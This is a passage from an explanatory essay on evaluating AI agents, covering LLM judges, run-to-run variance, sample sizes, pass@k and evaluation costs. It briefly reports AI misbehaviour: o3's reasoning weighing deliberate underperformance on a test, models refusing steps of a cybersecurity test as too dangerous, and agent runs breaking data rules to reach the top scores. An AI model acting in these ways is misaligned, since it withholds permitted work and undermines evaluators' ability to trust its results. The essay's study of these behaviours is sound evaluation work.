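The judges found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Removing every task that GPT-5 flagged would have discarded 12 good tasks. The judges were useful for choosing which tasks people should check, but not for making the final decision. Their recall may also be overstated, because they produced a first list before people checked the tasks, which could have influenced the human labels.

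Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a judge detects 95% of the runs where an agent cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a test set with equal numbers of both, 95% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 real runs involve cheating, the judge flags 9 or 10 of them along with about 50 honest runs, so only about 16% of its flags are correct. A balanced test set helps evaluators find a judge's mistakes, but they have to adjust the precision measured on it before applying that figure to the full collection.

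*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built to detect refusals in a cybersecurity test. Scores had been unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read some of the logs, they found that models were declining steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so they wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The judge matched the human labels in 99.0% of cases, but only one researcher had assigned those labels. The researchers also refined the rubric after reviewing the judge's results, then tested it against the same labels. A fresh set of runs would have given a fairer estimate of the final rubric's accuracy.

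Dubois and colleagues list several errors that judging models make. Judges sometimes start doing the task instead of assessing it, report events that are not in the log, or overlook details in the middle of a long log. Some favour longer answers or the output of similar models. Requiring a judge to cite the relevant passage makes its claims easier to check. People should also review a sample of the runs that the judge does not flag, because it may have missed problems in them.

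### What reasoning text can and can't show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal things that their actions don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included the option of deliberately doing badly on a test, though the model then answered honestly. A log of the answer alone would not have shown this.

But evaluators often can't see the full reasoning. OpenAI's summaries may leave out the step that mattered. The harness that ARC Prize adapted for GPT-6 Astra passes "opaque reasoning state" from one request to the next. In such a setup, the log can include everything the evaluator sent without showing, in readable form, everything that influenced the model.

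Even complete reasoning text may not explain an action. Dubois and colleagues cite earlier research on this problem, including Turpin and colleagues' 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A model might write that it added a semaphore to prevent a collision when it was mainly copying a familiar layout. Gumaan similarly found that some models became more likely to repeat a move simply because its text was in the conversation. Reading an agent's reasoning would probably not reveal this influence.

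Evaluators can test a model's stated reason for an action by restoring the run and removing the supposed cause. If a model says it added a semaphore because threads 1 and 3 collided, the evaluator can return to that turn, remove the collision from the test result and ask for the next action many times. If the model adds the semaphore as often without the collision as with it, the collision was probably not the main reason. The evaluator would also need to remove any earlier mention of the collision, including in the model's own reasoning, which is impossible when the provider hides that reasoning.

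## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

Maram ran each agent three times in ParallelOPM. By the usual statistical standard, three runs per agent are too few to show that one agent is better than another, even if one succeeds every time and the other never does. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from an 80% success rate takes about 82 runs of each agent. The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the difference and on how much each agent's results vary from run to run.

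### Why the same agent gets different results

In a closed environment the tasks and the checker stay the same, so most of the variation between runs comes from the model and the servers that run it. The software usually draws tokens at random. Even at temperature zero, the output can change with the server's load, because the load affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order affects rounding. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research in which the number and type of graphics processors also changed reasoning models' answers at temperature zero.

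*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces, token by token, how a small difference between two runs grew. An agent built on the model Qwen3-32B was asked to add a method to Django, a Python web framework, in two runs at temperature zero. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

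Pairs of runs by DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. Each later turn is another chance for that difference to change an action, so Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, although they did not test this.

A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 in all three runs. An evaluator who ran each model once could have concluded either that Qwen was far better or that the two were equally bad.

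### How much benchmark scores move

Averaging over many tasks evens out much, but not all, of this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. They made ten full passes with each of the 12 combinations, or 60,000 runs in total. Each combination's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from a single pass could easily be luck.

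Scores never varied less at temperature zero than at the recommended setting, as measured by their standard deviation. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, also solved only 20.4% of tasks at temperature zero, compared with 31.4% at its recommended temperature with the same scaffold. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero for repeatability may therefore get scores that still vary and that underestimate how well the agent would perform at the setting people would actually use.

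The researchers calculate how many full passes each agent needs with a standard formula:

n = 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. Setting z₁ = 1.96 gives a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% *power*. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points then takes 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² ≈ 9 passes per agent, which is 4,500 runs on this benchmark. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 passes.

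Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 over three full passes. Its verdicts come partly from a language model, and when that model judged the same stored runs three times, the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. A deterministic checker removes the variation from judging.

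### One task, 52 runs per agent

A team choosing an agent for its own work may care about one task more than an average over 500. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this case with their flight-delay task, in which agents improve a prediction program. They combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. The average scores of the best and worst agents were 0.0095 apart, on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two runs of the same agent differed by 0.0147 on average.

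The researchers then calculated how often a small study would rank two agents in the wrong order. For pairs of agents that used the same model, they compared every possible set of three runs from one agent with every possible set of three from the other. The agent with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair, while a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

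The researchers estimate that separating the best and worst scaffolds would take about 39 runs of each with GLM-5.3 and about 113 with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. These estimates are probably too low, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the results, and luck tends to exaggerate the widest gap. Replacing the smaller model with the larger one made a bigger difference, 0.0091, which takes about 21 runs of each to detect. Even so, with only one run of each model, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

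A few runs are more useful for getting a good result than for ranking agents. When the researchers took three runs, discarded any that broke the rules and kept the program that did best on the evaluation data, the median score on the hidden test was 0.0081 higher than for a single run, almost as much as the gain from the larger model. A team that needs one good program can stop after a few attempts, even if it doesn't know which agent is best.

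### When the highest scores break the rules

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, and these ten included the seven highest scores in the study. Five trained their models on the labelled evaluation file, which the rules allowed only for evaluation. The other five computed statistics from the whole batch of flights they were asked to score, so the prediction for one flight depended on which others were in the batch. None of the ten had access to the hidden test data, and their scores were accurate.

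Removing these runs lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. It barely affects the spread between the agents' averages, but it changes which scaffold leads with each model. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Hermes leads OpenCode by 0.7427 to 0.7417 if all runs count, but trails it by 0.7379 to 0.7400 if only the compliant runs count. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the other model, Hermes leads pi by 0.7459 to 0.7455 if all runs count, but trails it by 0.7441 to 0.7456 if only the compliant runs count. Four of the five runs that trained on the evaluation file came from Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash. All of these gaps are too small to show which scaffold is better, but removing the runs would still change the order on a leaderboard.

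Small studies will usually miss such behaviour. If 3.2% of runs break the rules, as in this study, a set of three runs has about a 9% chance of including a violation, and a set of ten about 28%. The researchers searched every delivered program for the two violations and read each suspicious case themselves. Evaluators need to make such checks before they rank the runs, because the highest score may be the one most likely to come from a violation.

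### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When the verdict is pass or fail, evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of m runs on a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(m, k) therefore counts every possible group of k runs, C(m − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts the groups that contain only successes.

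The same ten runs can make an agent look almost perfect by pass@k and unreliable by pass^k. Suppose the agent succeeds in 7 of the runs and k is 3. There are 120 possible groups of three runs. Only one consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.99. Thirty-five consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29.

For a benchmark, the evaluator calculates each measure for each task and then averages the results. The overall success rate is not enough to calculate them, because some tasks are much harder than others. DeepSWE-preview, using the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual figures are closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time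 and others almost never.

The choice between the measures depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@k suits a programming task with a thorough set of tests, because the user can run the agent several times and keep a solution that passes. It is less relevant if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Pass^k suits customer service, where each customer normally gets one attempt and every failure matters.

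### What three runs can show

A success rate from a small number of runs should come with a *confidence interval*, a range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. An exact 95% interval excludes rates so low that a result at least this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and rates so high that a result at least this bad would. If an agent succeeds in 3 of 3 runs, the lower end is the rate at which three successes in a row have a 2.5% chance:

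p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29

| Successes | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 21 of 30 | 51% to 85% |
| 30 of 30 | 88% to 100% |

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds could therefore still get a perfect score in ParallelOPM. A score of 1 or 2 out of 3 rules out almost no true success rates.

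To compare two agents, an evaluator can use Fisher's exact test. It assumes that both agents have the same chance of success and calculates how often luck alone would divide the successes at least as unevenly as in the actual result. Suppose one agent succeeds in 3 of 3 runs and the other in 0 of 3. There are 20 ways to distribute three successes among six runs, and two of them give all three to the same agent, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. A study with three runs per agent can never reach that threshold, because 3 of 3 against 0 of 3 is the most extreme result it can produce. With four runs each, 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 gives 2/70, or about 0.03.

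Even much larger samples can be too small to show whether a twofold difference in failure rates is due to chance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 12 of 156 runs with GLM-5.3 broke the rules or delivered a program that could not be scored, compared with 6 of 156 with the smaller model. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.22 for this difference.

The 0.05 threshold is also meant for a single comparison. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so an evaluator who tested every pair could get two or three false positives even if all the models were equally good. The evaluator can choose the most important comparison in advance or apply a stricter threshold to every comparison.

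### Why pooling runs can mislead

In *Evaluating OpenAI's GPT Models Through a Game*, Maram calls the difference between model generations "robust" despite the small samples, because the newer models solved 9 of 9 runs and the older ones 0 of 9. Fisher's test on these totals gives a p-value of about 0.00004, but the totals exclude gpt-5-mini, a newer model that solved only one of its three runs.

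The test also treats all 18 runs as independent evidence about two generations, although they came from six models on one puzzle. If the gpt-5.4 models had seen similar puzzles in training, for example, all nine successes could have the same cause. Counting each model once gives three successes against three failures and a p-value of 0.10 again. The pooled result is good evidence that these three gpt-5.4 models do better on this puzzle than the three GPT-4 models, but much weaker evidence about the generations in general or about other puzzles.

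Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much pooling can distort a result. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five runs per problem. A model that solves a problem once will usually solve it again, so the five runs contain much less information than runs on five different problems would. If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same problem and R is the number of runs per problem, pooling understates the variance of the score by a factor of

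1 + (R − 1)ρ

The median correlation was 0.744, which gives a factor of about 4. For predicting a model's performance on new problems, its 495 runs gave about as much information as 125 independent runs, and the pooled confidence interval was about half as wide as it should have been. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. For an evaluator interested only in those 99 problems, the pooled interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because it treated lasting differences in difficulty as random variation.

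Tasks can also be too similar to count as separate evidence. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines maths problems that a program generates by filling in templates. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.65 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they came from ten. A hundred seeded variations on one *Parallel* level would probably also reveal much less than a hundred different levels.

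### Choosing the number of runs

An evaluator should begin with the smallest difference that would change a decision. Suppose a team would switch agents if the success rate rose from 60% to 80%. The variance of one pass/fail run is p(1 − p), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at the average of the two rates. At 80% power and the 5% threshold, the formula from SWE-bench Verified then gives the number of runs per agent:

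n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.21 / 0.2² ≈ 82

Fisher's exact test is more conservative and would require about 90 runs. With only three runs per agent, the better agent would lead 54% of the time, tie 30% of the time and trail 15% of the time.

| True success rates | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 21 |
| 60% and 80% | about 82 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
| 75% and 80% | about 1,100 |

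Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs, so small studies should look for large differences. ParallelOPM's 33 runs would have allowed 16 runs for each of two models, enough to detect a difference of about 50 points on that one level.

The evaluator should also set the number of runs before starting. Adding runs until the p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

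### More tasks or more repeats?

Repeating the same task is the right choice if the claim is about that task alone, such as one a team wants to automate. A claim about concurrency puzzles in general requires testing more puzzles, because no number of runs on Level 8 can show how an agent would do on the other levels.

Most benchmarks use both, and Zhou and colleagues show what each contributes. With N tasks and R runs per task, the variance of the average score is

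(B + W/R) / N

where B measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and W measures how much results vary between runs on the same task. Repeats reduce only the second part, while adding tasks reduces both. In the LeetCode study, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, so W was small. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model.

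That study tested single answers, and agents that work over many turns may be less consistent. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. With these counts, the formulas of Zhou and colleagues suggest that unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by about 39%. The estimate is rough because the 32 scenarios are 16 tasks, each paired with two simulated users.

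Repeated runs become more valuable when two agents attempt the same tasks. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so comparing the agents task by task cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed many benchmarks this way and found that most of the remaining variation usually came from differences between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by at least 11 points to reach the 0.05 significance threshold if the evaluator compares overall scores from one run per problem. Comparing task by task or averaging over many runs lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

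The two studies answer different questions about repeats, so they may seem to disagree. Zhou and colleagues ask how well one model's score predicts its performance on new problems, and Wang asks how well shared problems can separate two models. Temperature also matters. On one benchmark, Wang found that differences between problems dominated at a temperature of 0.2, and differences between runs dominated at 0.8. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3.

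The best balance also depends on the price of a new task. For a fixed budget, Zhou and colleagues calculate the most efficient number of repeats as

R = √((W / B) × (cost of a new task / cost of one run))

With the LeetCode values, five repeats are best when creating and checking a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one run. If a program can generate good, varied puzzles almost for free, nearly all the budget should go to new puzzles. Two or three repeats are still worthwhile on at least some tasks, because a single run per task can't show how consistent an agent is.

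ParallelOPM had six levels. Testing two models three times on each level would have taken 36 runs, only three more than the study used. Six levels are still few, but Maram could have checked whether the same model did better on most of them.

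## What does a run cost, and what reduces the cost?

Most of the direct cost of a run is the fee for the model's tokens. Providers now typically charge five times as much for the tokens a model writes (output) as for the tokens it reads (input). An agent reads far more than it writes, because the scaffold usually resends the whole conversation at every turn. A conversation that grows to 44,000 tokens over 40 turns can therefore be billed as nearly a million tokens.

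### The token bill

Suppose the starting prompt, including the tool definitions, has s tokens, and each turn adds d more for the model's response and the environment's reply. On turn t the model reads s + (t − 1)d tokens, so the total input over T turns is

T·s + d·T(T − 1)/2

A 40-turn run with a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 new tokens per turn uses 200,000 + 780,000 = 980,000 input tokens. A 20-turn run uses 290,000. Halving the number of turns removes 70% of the input because the second term grows with the square of the number of turns.

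*Evaluating OpenAI's GPT Models Through a Game* reports figures of this size. o3-mini, which used nearly all of its 40 turns, averaged over a million input tokens per run, and gpt-5.4-nano averaged 293,000. But gpt-5.4-mini used 80,000 tokens in its five-turn run, compared with 35,000 under the example values. Its starting prompt must have been longer than 5,000 tokens, or each turn must have added more than 1,000. An evaluator should measure s and d in a few trial runs before setting a budget.

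Nearly all of the input is text that the model has already processed. With *prompt caching*, providers can store the processed text and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. In the 40-turn example, 44,000 input tokens are new and 936,000 are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the input bill equals that for 44,000 + 93,600 = 137,600 full-price tokens, or 14% of the original.

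The standard rate for cached tokens in Anthropic's *Pricing* is still a tenth of the input price, but the rate is lower for the newest models. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.40 per million cached tokens. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much in each category. Storing new text for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the input price. The table applies these prices to the 40-turn example, assuming that the model writes 500 tokens per turn.

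| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | $7.84 | $1.96 |
| Input with caching | $0.81 | $0.20 |
| Output | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| **Total without caching** | **$8.64** | **$2.16** |
| **Total with caching** | **$1.61** | **$0.40** |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices as Astra's but only $0.20 per million cached tokens, so the run would cost about $1.43.

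With caching, output accounts for about half the cost of a run. Output includes the model's reasoning tokens, which a budget based only on the visible conversation would leave out. If a model generated 200,000 reasoning tokens per run, as o3-mini did, they would cost $8 at Astra's prices, five times the total for the cached example.

Caching lowers the price of repeated text, but the amount of repeated text still grows with the square of the number of turns. A 200-turn version of the example would cost about $14 on Astra, nearly nine times as much as the 40-turn version, and repeated text would account for more than half of that cost.

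A cache also expires. Anthropic's cheapest option lasts five minutes. If every turn takes longer than that, perhaps because the agent is waiting for a slow test suite, each request stores the whole conversation again, and the input costs 25% more than it would without caching. A one-hour cache avoids this, but storing text in it costs twice the normal input price.

### What evaluations have cost

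Maram spent several hundred dollars for 33 usable runs on one level. Not repeating crashed runs saved money, but it can bias a result if, for example, long runs crash more often than short ones.

The total is higher than expected from the token counts. According to Kapoor and colleagues, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in September 2025. At those prices, 33 runs with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens each would have cost a little over $100. The other models had different prices, and some of the money may have gone on the trial runs in which Maram rewrote the prompt. Testing all eleven models three times on all six levels would have taken 198 runs. With caching, 198 runs like the 40-turn example would now cost about $320 at Astra's prices or $80 at Sol's.

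Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or about $1.84 per run. Running an agent once through every task cost an average of $13 on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. The team didn't test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an overview published in April 2026 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the lowest and highest costs of a full pass. Most of the models behind these figures date from 2025, and their prices are out of date.

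| Benchmark | What one full pass covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| τ-bench airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing results from 45 papers | $2 to $510 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that require web research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
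| PaperBench | Replicating 20 papers from scratch | about $9,500 |

Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly twice the current price of Claude Fable 5.2. The price of a model can also fall after its release, as when OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%. Evaluators should publish the number of new, cached and output tokens along with the bill and its date, so that others can work out the cost at current prices.

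More expensive runs did not reliably score higher. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, Princeton University lists two agents that both scored 9.2%, but a full pass cost $111.11 for the one built on o3 and $1.74 for the one built on o4-mini. Kapoor and colleagues also found that raising the reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

An automatic check can save much of the cost of grading, as PaperBench shows. Its agents have to replicate machine-learning papers, and a judging model grades the work against 8,316 criteria. With the older model o1, the runs cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. Grading added $1,320 with o3-mini as the judge. With o1 as the judge, grading would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice as much as the runs. By contrast, ParallelOPM's 10,001 simulations take milliseconds, according to Maram,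 so checking a submission costs almost nothing.

PaperBench also offers a version that grades the code without running it. This halves the cost of the runs and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but the score no longer measures whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

An environment with an automatic check can still be expensive to run. In MLE-bench, agents compete on 75 machine-learning problems, and each attempt at a problem lasts 24 hours on a graphics processor. At $1.50 an hour, the processors alone cost $2,700 for one attempt at all 75. Text puzzles and small databases need much less computing. OpenAI charges $0.03 for 20 minutes in a container with 1 GB of memory.

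Repeating runs multiplies all of these costs. The overview estimates that eight runs per task would raise the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Caching does almost nothing to lower the cost per run as repeats are added, because the runs share only the starting prompt, which accounts for 5,000 of the 44,000 new tokens in the 40-turn example. Princeton University has paused adding new models to the leaderboard while it studies how reliably agents perform.

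### How the scaffold changes the bill

In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared the cost of running the same flight-delay job with six scaffolds, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash through the hosting service Ollama Cloud. Over three runs per scaffold, the average run cost $0.08 with the scaffold pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. These costs are estimates based on list prices, because the researchers had flat-rate subscriptions.

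Most of the difference in cost came from caching. The service read 97% to 98% of pi's input from its cache, but only 2% to 11% of Claude Code's. If Claude Code had had the same cached share as pi, its runs would have cost about $0.20 each. Caching therefore explains a roughly ninefold difference, and the remaining factor of about 2.5 arose because Claude Code used more tokens.

The researchers' logs showed that with DeepSeek V4 Flash, none of Claude Code's 338 requests read more than half of its prompt from the cache. The same scaffold on the same service had 96% to 97% of its input cached with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so Claude Code alone did not cause the problem. The researchers did not find the cause. An evaluator who recorded only total tokens would have missed the caching problem and might have concluded that Claude Code was inherently expensive.

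A scaffold can also break the cache by editing the conversation. Suppose it keeps only the starting prompt and the last ten turns to save tokens. Total input in the 40-turn example falls from 980,000 to 545,000 tokens. But from turn 12 onwards, each request drops an old turn, so the text after the starting prompt no longer matches the previous request and the model must process it again at full price. On Astra the run would cost about $3.37, roughly twice as much as sending the full history with caching. Periodically replacing old turns with a summary breaks the cache less often.

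GPT-6 Astra's costs on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games fit this pattern. Software developer Simon Willison reports that the evaluation cost $26,000 with the standard harness, which discards old messages, and $19,000 with one adapted to OpenAI's interface. The adapted harness also preserved the model's reasoning, so caching may explain only part of the saving.

Other comparisons vary both the scaffold and the model. Kapoor and colleagues report a ninefold cost difference between two agents with nearly equal accuracy on Online Mind2Web. SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, and BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577. The models had different prices, so the scaffolds account for an unknown part of the gap.

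Costs also vary between identical runs. Three runs of the scaffold Hermes on the flight-delay job cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. Across 25 combinations of scaffold and model, the most expensive of three runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. A budget based on one trial run could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A cheaper model can make repeated runs affordable. To separate the best and worst scaffolds on each model, the researchers estimated that they would need 39 runs each of pi and Hermes with GLM-5.3, and 113 runs each of pi and OpenCode with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. At list prices without caching, the GLM-5.3 runs would cost about $750 and the Flash runs about $116. But the Flash result would apply only to Flash, because the order of the scaffolds changed from one model to another.

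The smaller model was also better value for a team that only wants a good program. Keeping the best of three attempts with GLM-5.3 Flash gave a median score of 0.7473 and cost about a fifth as much as one attempt with GLM-5.3, which had a median score of 0.7482.

### Ways to save, and how they can bias the result

Using only tasks of middling difficulty can reduce the cost of an evaluation, since a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. Researcher Franck Ndzomga kept only the tasks that earlier agents had passed 30% to 70% of the time. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, this cut the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while largely preserving the ranking. On question-and-answer tests, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change to the ranking. Agent tests are harder to shorten because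 each remaining task is still a long run with its own random variation.

The score on the selected tasks does not estimate the score on the full benchmark. The selection also removes the hard tasks on which a new model might show a new ability, and the easy ones on which an unreliable agent might occasionally fail. As models improve, different tasks become moderately difficult, so evaluators have to select again. They should base the selection on different runs from those they report, because with only three runs per task, an agent may pass a task once even though it usually passes it.

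In ParallelOPM, every model that solved the level had passed a test before turn 15, so an evaluator could stop any run that had not passed one by then. In the 40-turn example, this would cut a stopped run's input from 980,000 to 180,000 tokens and its cost on Astra, with caching, from $1.61 to $0.55.

Stopping runs early may end some that would have recovered. ParallelOPM had 17 solved runs. Even if none of them passed its first test after turn 14, up to 16% of successes could still come from runs that do, at 95% confidence. The rule would also penalize agents that plan for a long time before testing. To measure the loss, the evaluator can choose a random tenth of the runs in advance and let them continue to the full limit.

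Stopping a study early can reduce the number of runs. If a team requires 30 successes in 30 runs, it can stop at the first failure, which for an agent with an 80% success rate would take about five runs on average. But the share of successes up to that point is a biased estimate of the agent's success rate, because the sequence always ends with a failure. When a study compares agents, stopping as soon as one appears to be ahead makes false positives more likely.

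A limit of 20 turns saves 70% of the input tokens in the longest runs, but the evaluation then measures only whether an agent can succeed within 20 turns. This puts agents that make one change per turn at a disadvantage to those that make several. Evaluators who can afford a longer limit can record the turn on which each run succeeds and calculate the success rate for any shorter limit afterwards. This works only if the agent doesn't know the limit, since an agent that knows it has 20 turns may work differently from one that knows it has 40.

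Accepting delays can reduce the cost of a run. OpenAI takes 30% off some requests if it can take up to two hours to respond, and 40% off if it can take up to eight. Anthropic halves the price of requests sent in batches. These discounts suit work that needs only one response, such as judging a finished log. An agent has to wait for each response before it can act, so 40 turns at eight hours each could take 13 days. The cache may also expire while the agent waits, which can cost more than the discount saves. A change in the environment or model during that time would also affect the result.

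Kapoor and colleagues published their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so other researchers can study those runs without paying to repeat them. Princeton University encrypts the files to keep web crawlers from collecting the benchmark's tasks and answers. Using a result twice halves its cost, but selecting tasks of middling difficulty can save more than that. The Hugging Face overview therefore seems to overstate the savings when it claims that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods of shortening benchmarks combined.

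Shared logs cover only the agents that someone chose to run, often with models that people no longer use. If many teams search the same logs for patterns, some will find patterns that arose by chance. A team that adds its own runs to old ones may mistake a change in the provider's service for a difference between agents. Such changes are easier to spot when the logs share a common format and record complete settings.

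### Labour

Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built a shared harness that reduced this to hours. Building the harness was a large engineering project. OSWorld's developers found that checking tasks also takes time. For ParallelOPM, Maram had to write the tools and revise the prompt and the submission rule.

Reading logs can cost as much as producing them. ParallelOPM's 33 runs could contain up to 1,320 turns. At half a minute per turn, one person would need 11 hours to read and label them, and a second person would need another 11 hours to check the labels. At $50 an hour, those 22 hours would cost $1,100, which is probably more than running the models cost.

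A judging model is much cheaper because it reads the finished conversation once rather than rereading it at every turn. Judging the 40-turn example takes about 45,000 tokens, or $0.40 on Astra with a short answer. Kapoor and colleagues used language models in this way to examine 1,634 logs, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. Reading a few logs from a small pilot could have exposed the leaked test examples in the τ-bench scaffold before the team paid for the full set of runs.

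### Are the behavioural data worth the expense?

Maram argues that the behavioural data justify the cost per run when the choice of model has high stakes. ParallelOPM is weak evidence for this, because the pass/fail results and token counts already favoured gpt-5.4-nano over o3-mini. The detailed records suggested reasons for the difference, such as o3-mini's long reasoning without better placements, but these would not have changed the choice.

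Other studies give better reasons to pay for the extra information. The τ-bench airline logs showed which of two models with similar success rates gave in to customers more often, and checks of the flight-delay programs ruled out the seven with the highest scores. In both cases the information would have changed the decision, but only because the researchers looked for it, so logs are worth paying for only if someone reads them.

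Whether the whole evaluation pays for itself depends largely on how often the team will use the agent. Suppose a team is choosing between Astra and Sol for a job that resembles the 40-turn example. Running each model the 82 times needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one would cost about $165 with caching. If Sol were good enough, it would save $1.21 per job, and the team would recover the token cost after about 140 jobs. Adding a person-week of labour at $3,000 raises this to about 2,600 jobs. A team with only a few hundred jobs would do better to try both models on a few of them and read those logs closely, unless a single failure could be very costly.

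## Which domains beyond concurrency games suit the design?

In *Evaluating OpenAI's GPT Models Through a Game*, Maram argues that the design works in any domain where a model takes a series of actions, gets feedback and has to reach a goal that a program can verify, though the study covers only one puzzle. Benchmarks in other fields support part of the claim. Command-line work, databases and formal proof suit the design well, but websites and computer operations need compromises that change what the test measures.

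### Five conditions

Sequence, feedback and a verifiable goal are not enough. Booking a flight on an airline's website has all three, but an evaluator can't put the airline's seats back and run the task again. A domain suits the design to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. The evaluator can capture the whole state and restore it.
2. The harness can record every action, along with what the agent saw when it acted.
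3. A program can decide whether the result counts as success.
4. Checking a result takes far less work than producing it.
5. The simulation keeps whatever makes the real task difficult.

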